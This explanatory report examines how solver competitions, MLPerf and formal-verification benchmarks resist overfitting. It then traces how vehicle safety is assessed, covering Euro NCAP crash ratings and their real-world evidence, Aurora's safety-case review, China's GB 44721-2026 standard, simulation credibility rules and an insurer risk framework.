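Developers tune their tools to the problems they can see. Biere and colleagues point out that the winner of the 2022 SAT competition was a modified version of the 2021 winner, which was itself a modified version of the 2020 winner. Each team could test its changes on the previous year's problems. A solver could even store the answers to old problems in a table.

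The SAT Competition's main remedy is to use new problems every year. The 2020 results suggest that this works, since the same solvers led whether they were ranked on only the new problems or on the full set.

Even with new problems, a good score may not carry over to practical use. Biere and colleagues cite a study that tested solvers on problems from SMT. A solver that came second in one of the two rankings came seventh in the other. Another study found that recent winners did no better than MiniSat on most families of a related optimisation problem. On a third task, however, a recent solver was far better than MiniSat. Competition results therefore seem a reasonable guide to overall progress but a poor way to choose a solver for a particular job.

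SMT-COMP's organisers instead scramble each problem slightly so that a solver can't recognise it from surface features such as its wording. To choose problems at random, they combine numbers sent in by the competitors with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index, so that nobody can rig the selection. Scrambling makes it harder to look up stored answers, but developers can still tune a solver to the kinds of problem in the library.

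Teams can tune their tools to SV-COMP more easily, because its programs and expected answers are public. They can also submit their tools repeatedly before the final run, see the results and fix errors. Where SV-COMP requires a witness, a tool can't score just by looking up the expected answer, but a high score may still partly reflect familiarity with the programs.

Old problems also become too easy. Fichte and colleagues found that a modern solver needed less than a second for almost all the SAT problems from a challenge held in 1992 and 1993. Organisers can remove such problems or add harder ones. MLCommons announced five new models and an update to a sixth in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026). Such changes keep a benchmark useful for comparing current products, but make it harder to compare products from different years.

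Companies can also choose the categories that suit them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places in the same round, using different models, scenarios and system sizes. Google did not take part, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The closed division makes comparisons fair within a category, but companies don't have to enter the same categories. SMT-COMP runs a category only if at least two teams enter it, which solves part of this problem. By contrast, Mallob won the SAT Competition's 2026 cloud track as the only qualified entrant.

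A team can also win a solver competition with a small change to someone else's solver. Since 2026, SMT-COMP has required a team that builds on another group's solver to submit the original as well. The team can win a category only if its version improves on the original's score by at least 10%. The organisers run both versions on the same problems, which separates the effect of the change from the quality of the original. A safety benchmark needs the same kind of comparison to separate the effect of verification from the quality of the car.

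### Galois's proposal for AI laboratories

Language models can now write code and proofs, which makes AI laboratories potential users of verification benchmarks. In 2026, Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argued that benchmarks shape what leading AI laboratories try to improve. If laboratories could easily measure how well their models verify software, they would have more reason to improve that ability, and machine-checked proofs might become cheap and common.

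Galois, a US company that specialises in formal methods, proposes three criteria for a good benchmark:

- The tasks should come from real software engineering, not puzzles.
- The results should show where a model's reasoning fails and whether it recovers, as well as whether it passes.
- The test problems should stay secret, because a model may have seen public ones during training.

The argument is plausible, but the article gives no example of a laboratory that changed its priorities because of a verification benchmark. Galois also has an interest in the argument because it is running two such projects, Metron and Praxis. The competitions offer some indirect support. SAT developers work on past competition problems, and several software verification tools got much better at checking neural-network code after Manino and colleagues released an early version of their benchmark.

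Keeping a benchmark secret matters even when a computer can check every proof. If a language model repeats a proof from its training data, the proof is still valid, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle new software. Galois nevertheless includes SV-COMP, whose programs and answers are public, among the benchmarks that have helped raise standards.

If laboratories respond to benchmarks, a benchmark that counted proofs would encourage them to build models that prove more properties, whether or not those properties prevent accidents.

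### What a safety benchmark can copy

In both the competitions and MLPerf, participants share a format or a set of standard models, organisers hold regular rounds, and users help supply or choose the problems. Participants also gain something, such as recognition for researchers or sales for manufacturers. A safety benchmark could copy all of these conditions. For example, it could define a standard file format for traffic encounters and ask each team to contribute 20 new encounters.

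Rules that depend on exact answers are harder to adapt to autonomous systems. The SAT Competition can disqualify a solver for one wrong answer because a correct solver never gives one. But a car that crashes once in a benchmark may still be safer than its rivals, and a car may have no crashes only because it was tested on too few trips.

The SAT Competition can also accept problems from anyone, however rare they are in practice, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how often the problem comes up. But if teams contributed traffic encounters to a driving benchmark, the organisers would have to weight each one by its frequency on real roads. Otherwise, a team could improve its score by contributing many encounters that its own car handles well.

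MLPerf shows that a benchmark can succeed without exact proofs. In the automotive version, participants measure speed over as many as 100,000 queries and can complete a run in about a day. But buyers want speed for its own sake and can measure it again after delivery. A carmaker that bought a controller for its safety score might need years of crash records to check the score. Carmakers could start asking for such a score in price quotations long before then, so wide use would not be evidence that the score predicts accidents.

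## How safety tests came into use for vehicles

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crash-tests new cars and rates them from zero to five stars. It published its first results in 1997, before anyone could check whether the ratings predicted injuries on the road. Manufacturers attacked the tests, but buyers took notice of them, and researchers later compared the ratings with data from real crashes. Automated driving has no equivalent yet, and companies and governments assess it mainly through written safety arguments, audits and official approval.

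### Euro NCAP's first results

TRL, a British transport research laboratory, suggested the programme that became Euro NCAP, and the UK Department of Transport took it up in 1995, according to Euro NCAP's *Creating a market for safety* (2005). In November 1996 the Swedish National Road Administration, the motoring federation FIA and the consumer group International Testing were the first to join the department. They based their tests on crash procedures that were about to become European law. In the frontal test, only part of the car's front hits a deformable barrier, as in a collision between two cars whose fronts partly overlap.

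Euro NCAP's first results covered seven small cars. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* describes a test in which the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar. Soon after the results were published, the Rover 100 went off sale because they had deterred so many buyers.

Manufacturers said that no car could achieve four stars and, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), that cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Four stars were therefore achievable, but the S40's result doesn't show that the ratings had already made cars safer, because a car takes years to design.

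The Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars in 2001, and a small car, the Renault Modus, earned five stars in 2004. The European Commission notes that manufacturers who had been "very hostile" later used their stars in advertisements. More than 90% of cars sold in Europe have a rating, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*.

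Protection for pedestrians improved much more slowly than protection for occupants. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that none of the first cars scored more than two points for it. Years later, the European Commission could name only one car with four stars for pedestrian protection, and fewer than 7% of tested cars had three. The Commission expected improvement only once a new law came into force. One likely reason is that pedestrian protection benefits people other than the car's buyer. Publishing a safety score may therefore do little for people who don't choose the product.

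To keep its test demanding, Euro NCAP raises the requirements for each star while leaving the maximum at five. It updates the procedures about every two years and sets out larger changes every five. This pushes manufacturers to keep improving, but it also means that a car that earned five stars in 2001 met a lower standard than one that earns five stars today.

### Comparing stars with injuries on the road

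The European Commission states that cars with three or four stars are about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. The best comparisons use crashes between two cars, because both drivers experience the same road, weather and closing speed. If researchers count the crashes in which each driver was seriously hurt, then

risk ratio = (both hurt + only the driver of the higher-rated car hurt) ÷ (both hurt + only the driver of the lower-rated car hurt)

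Suppose both drivers were hurt in 20 crashes, only the driver of the higher-rated car in 50, and only the other driver in 80. The driver of the higher-rated car was then hurt in 70 crashes and the other driver in 100, so the ratio is 0.7, or 30% less risk in the higher-rated car.

Weight can distort this ratio. When two cars meet head-on and come to rest against each other, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed:

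change in speed = closing speed × weight of the other car ÷ combined weight

If a car of 1,800 kilograms and one of 1,200 collide head-on at a combined speed of 100 km/h, the heavier car's velocity changes by 40 km/h and the lighter car's by 60 km/h. If heavier cars also tend to have more stars, some of the benefit that researchers attribute to the stars comes from weight. The drivers can differ too, for example in age or seat belt use.

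Fu and Lee (2022), in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, review earlier studies of how safety ratings relate to injuries. Lie and Tingvall found that drivers in cars with better Euro NCAP ratings had a lower risk of severe or fatal injury, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. Studies of the American ratings had more mixed results. One found a much smaller benefit than its researchers expected, and another found that most of the ratings did not predict injuries to back-seat passengers.

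Fu and Lee examined the American ratings using police reports on 7,381 two-vehicle crashes in Maryland between 2015 and 2020. They allowed for factors such as the driver's age, the point of impact, the lighting and the speed limit. For most men, a higher star rating went with a lower risk of severe injury. For women, a higher overall or frontal rating reduced the risk by only about 5% on average, and the effect varied greatly between drivers. They cite earlier researchers who attributed this difference to test dummies modelled on men. The United States did not add a female dummy to its frontal test until 2003.

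These results are less certain than the number of crashes suggests. More than 90% of the cars had four or five stars, which left few low-rated cars for comparison. The study also found that drivers of models more than six years old were 17.6% less likely to be severely hurt. Fu and Lee conclude that newer models offered no extra protection, but people may drive older cars differently or on different roads.

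Studies of crashes also leave out the crashes that a car avoids. Suppose a car model has 100 crashes, 10 of them with serious injuries, and automatic braking would prevent 60 of the crashes, including 4 of the serious ones. Crashes with serious injuries would fall from 10 to 6, but their share of all crashes would rise from 10% to 15%, so the safer car would rank lower in a study of serious injuries per crash.

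The evidence is mixed for pedestrians. *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, a German study, describes the validity of laboratory tests for real pedestrian crashes as unclear and still debated. Strandroth and colleagues, whom Fu and Lee cite, found that pedestrians suffered less severe injuries when hit by cars with better Euro NCAP pedestrian ratings.

National casualty totals are the weakest evidence. In an article about Euro NCAP's achievements, the car website CarSession reports that serious and fatal injuries to people in cars fell 63%, from 23,000 in 1997 to 8,500 in 2015. Over the same years, the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed or seriously injured fell 41%, from 14,500 to 8,500. If general changes such as better roads and medical care had reduced both totals by 41%, the total for people in cars would have fallen to about 13,500 anyway. That would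 leave a reduction of 5,000, about a third of the total fall in car casualties, for everything that specifically protected people in cars, including seat-belt use and new laws as well as crash ratings. Even this comparison is rough, since the amount of driving, walking and cycling changed too.

American regulators reported that the probability of a life-threatening injury in rated cars had fallen by about a third, as measured in controlled crash tests. This shows that manufacturers designed cars to do better in the test, but only crash records can show whether people benefited.

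### Tests of driver assistance

Euro NCAP now also tests whether a car can avoid a crash. Since 2023, getting full marks in one part of the rating has required a system that directly monitors the driver. In 2026 Euro NCAP reorganised the rating into four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Driver monitoring and assistance with speed and steering count towards the safe-driving part.

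The benefit of driver assistance depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a cruise controller handles 95 of 100 hazards correctly. An attentive driver might handle four of the other five, leaving one crash, while a driver who has come to rely on the system might handle only one, leaving four. A track test of the controller would give the same result in both cases. According to the paper on Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring plans, the benefit should therefore be larger if the car combines monitoring with assistance, for example by reacting earlier when the driver looks away.

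### Safety cases and the review of Aurora

Crash tests can't establish whether a self-driving car is safe, because its safety depends too much on what it meets on the road. Developers therefore write a safety case. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, defines this as a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that its vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads. Developers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

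Aurora distinguishes product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results carefully. For the car that follows another, a proof that the controller keeps a safe gap would be product evidence, and a record that a second engineer had checked the specification would be process evidence. The safety case would also need evidence that the real brakes and radar match the proof's assumptions. A proof therefore fits naturally into a safety case, but there is no fixed rule for how much it should count.

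Aurora promised not to launch driverless trucks until its safety case was "closed", and said it was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. This percentage has the same weakness as the share of properties proved, because the remaining 3% could include the most important claims.

In early 2026, when its driverless network was already expanding, Aurora hired Edge Case, a company that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, to review its whole safety case. Edge Case spent three months on the review. It compared the case with guidance from the American road-safety regulator and with industry standards, including UL 4600 for safety cases and ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics. It examined the structure of the entire argument but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself, and concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively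 maintained".

The review is evidence that Aurora has an organised argument and keeps it up to date, which matters because an outsider can't assess a disorganised one. But none of these findings is an accident rate, and a sample can miss weak claims. If a safety case had 1,000 claims and a reviewer found no fault in a random sample of 50, more than 50 claims could still be faulty under the zero-failure rule. One faulty claim about braking could matter more than all the other faulty ones. Edge Case's announcement gives neither the size of its sample nor any faults it found.

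The two companies disclosed that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he takes no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence its reports. That reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because Edge Case was assessing a paying client whose chief executive helps oversee Edge Case. Publishing the full report, including the claims the reviewers questioned, would let outsiders judge the work.

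Other developers have commissioned similar reviews. Torc (2025), which also develops self-driving trucks, hired Edge Case for a series of assessments. Waymo (2025) had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its safety-case programme and the remote staff who assist its cars.

### China's mandatory standard

Governments can require evidence that a vehicle is safe before a company sells it. China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state even if nobody takes over.

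An L3 or L4 autonomous driving system in China must be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive human driver", according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles, and drunk or distracted drivers cause half of them while driving a tenth of the miles. The other drivers have 2 crashes in 900,000 miles, or about 2.2 per million. A system with 3 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the standard. Regulators would struggle to apply such a number because crash records rarely show how attentive each driver was.

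Approval has three stages. Assessors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, from design to vehicles already on the road. They then review the manufacturer's safety file, and independent testing organisations run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. These tests can catch an obviously bad system, but they can't establish that crashes are rare. A hundred tests without a failure would suggest only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so approval has to depend heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence.

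These accounts do not mention any credit for formal verification, and neither does the short notice by TechNode, which adds that the standard covers remote assistance. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof in its safety file, but the accounts do not describe any test that the proof would replace.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) is an online guide compiled with language models, and its author warns that it is not authoritative. It reports that China's automotive standards committee opened a consultation on six draft documents in November 2026. Their subjects include how to test driving systems built around a single learned model. The guide also describes a draft traffic law that would let authorities act on problems that appear after approval, by suspending an unsafe automated system or ordering a recall.

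### A standard for trustworthy simulation

The United Nations has adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and to show that their simulations are credible. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that a new ISO document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, gives manufacturers and regulators a common way to do this.

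It has assessors look at how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how a company uses it. For the car that follows another, they might compare simulated and real braking distances, check how the developers test changes to the simulator, and ask whether the company uses a simulator checked only on dry roads to make claims about wet ones. In the pedestrian tests by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, a difference that a performance check should reveal.

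Highways News does not mention formal verification, and the document concerns simulation, so the document is unlikely to give credit for a proof itself. It could still help with a proof, which also depends on a model of the vehicle that engineers could compare with track data in the same way. The document can support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

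In China, Zhang, Lü and colleagues propose a similar assessment in *Simulation Credibility Assessment System for Type Approval of Autonomous Driving Products* (2026). They come from a vehicle-certification company, a university and a carmaker. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

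### Machine learning in aircraft

Since 2011, a supplement to the aviation industry's software standard, known as DO-333 in the United States, has let developers of conventional software use formal analysis, such as proofs, in place of some reviews and tests. They must show that the analysis is sound and justify its assumptions. The supplement relies on tracing code back to written requirements, which is hard for a trained network because no engineer chose its individual weights to meet a requirement.

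The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a network is stable and robust. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on a joint study of this approach, using a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, the same application that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have also worked together on a standard for learned components in aircraft.

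EASA's approach would give formal verification a clearer role than published accounts of the road standards do. But it would credit verification for showing that the network has a particular property, which does not necessarily reduce accidents.

### A human baseline for insurers

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a financial reason to want the risk measured. In June 2026, Lockton, an insurance broker, and Nexar, a company that collects video from cameras in cars, announced a framework for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers (Lockton and Nexar, 2026). One part rates how risky an area and its driving conditions are. Another lets developers test their systems on difficult situations that Nexar has selected from its recordings.

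Nexar claims that its data cover 10 billion miles of driving. That distance is enough, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, to estimate the human death rate to within about 20%. The estimate would apply to drivers with Nexar cameras, who may not be typical. It would also leave the main problem unsolved, because automated cars have driven far too few miles to estimate their death rate as precisely.

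Nexar also reports that its model predicts collisions with 99.4% average precision. That figure measures how well the model recognises danger in video, and doesn't show that an automated car with a better score will have fewer accidents. Results on a set of selected hard cases don't show this either, unless someone weights each case by how often it occurs.

Nexar's clients include Waymo and Nvidia, and Lockton makes its money from insurance, though a Nexar executive described the standard as the work of people without "a stake in the outcome". Insurers have not yet published claims data for systems with different scores, so the framework's value remains an unverified company assertion.

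### Who pays, who tests and who acts

| Assessment | Who backs or commissions it | Who tests or reviews | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP stars | Governments and motoring and consumer groups | Euro NCAP | Buyers, and manufacturers competing for them |
| Aurora's safety-case review | Aurora | Edge Case | Aurora, and customers and regulators who trust the review |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | The Chinese government | The manufacturer, then independent assessors and testing organisations | Authorities, who can keep a vehicle off the market |
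| Lockton and Nexar's framework | Lockton and Nexar | Nexar, with systems that developers submit | Insurers, if they adopt it |

Euro NCAP could not ban the Rover 100, but its results ended the car's sales because they reached people deciding whether to buy one. Euro NCAP also tests every new model that sells in large numbers, so a manufacturer can't avoid a bad score by declining to take part. Aurora, by contrast, chose to commission its review and chose the reviewer. Companies with weaker safety cases can decide not to commission a review, so published reviews would be favorable on average even if every reviewer were strict.

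An organisation that wanted to copy Euro NCAP would need access to each vehicle's software, which it can't get just by buying a car and crashing it. It would also have to test more often, because a car model's structure stays the same after its crash test, but a developer can update an automated car's software overnight and change how it drives. A proof or benchmark score for the old software would apply to the new version only if someone had checked that the update did not affect the result.
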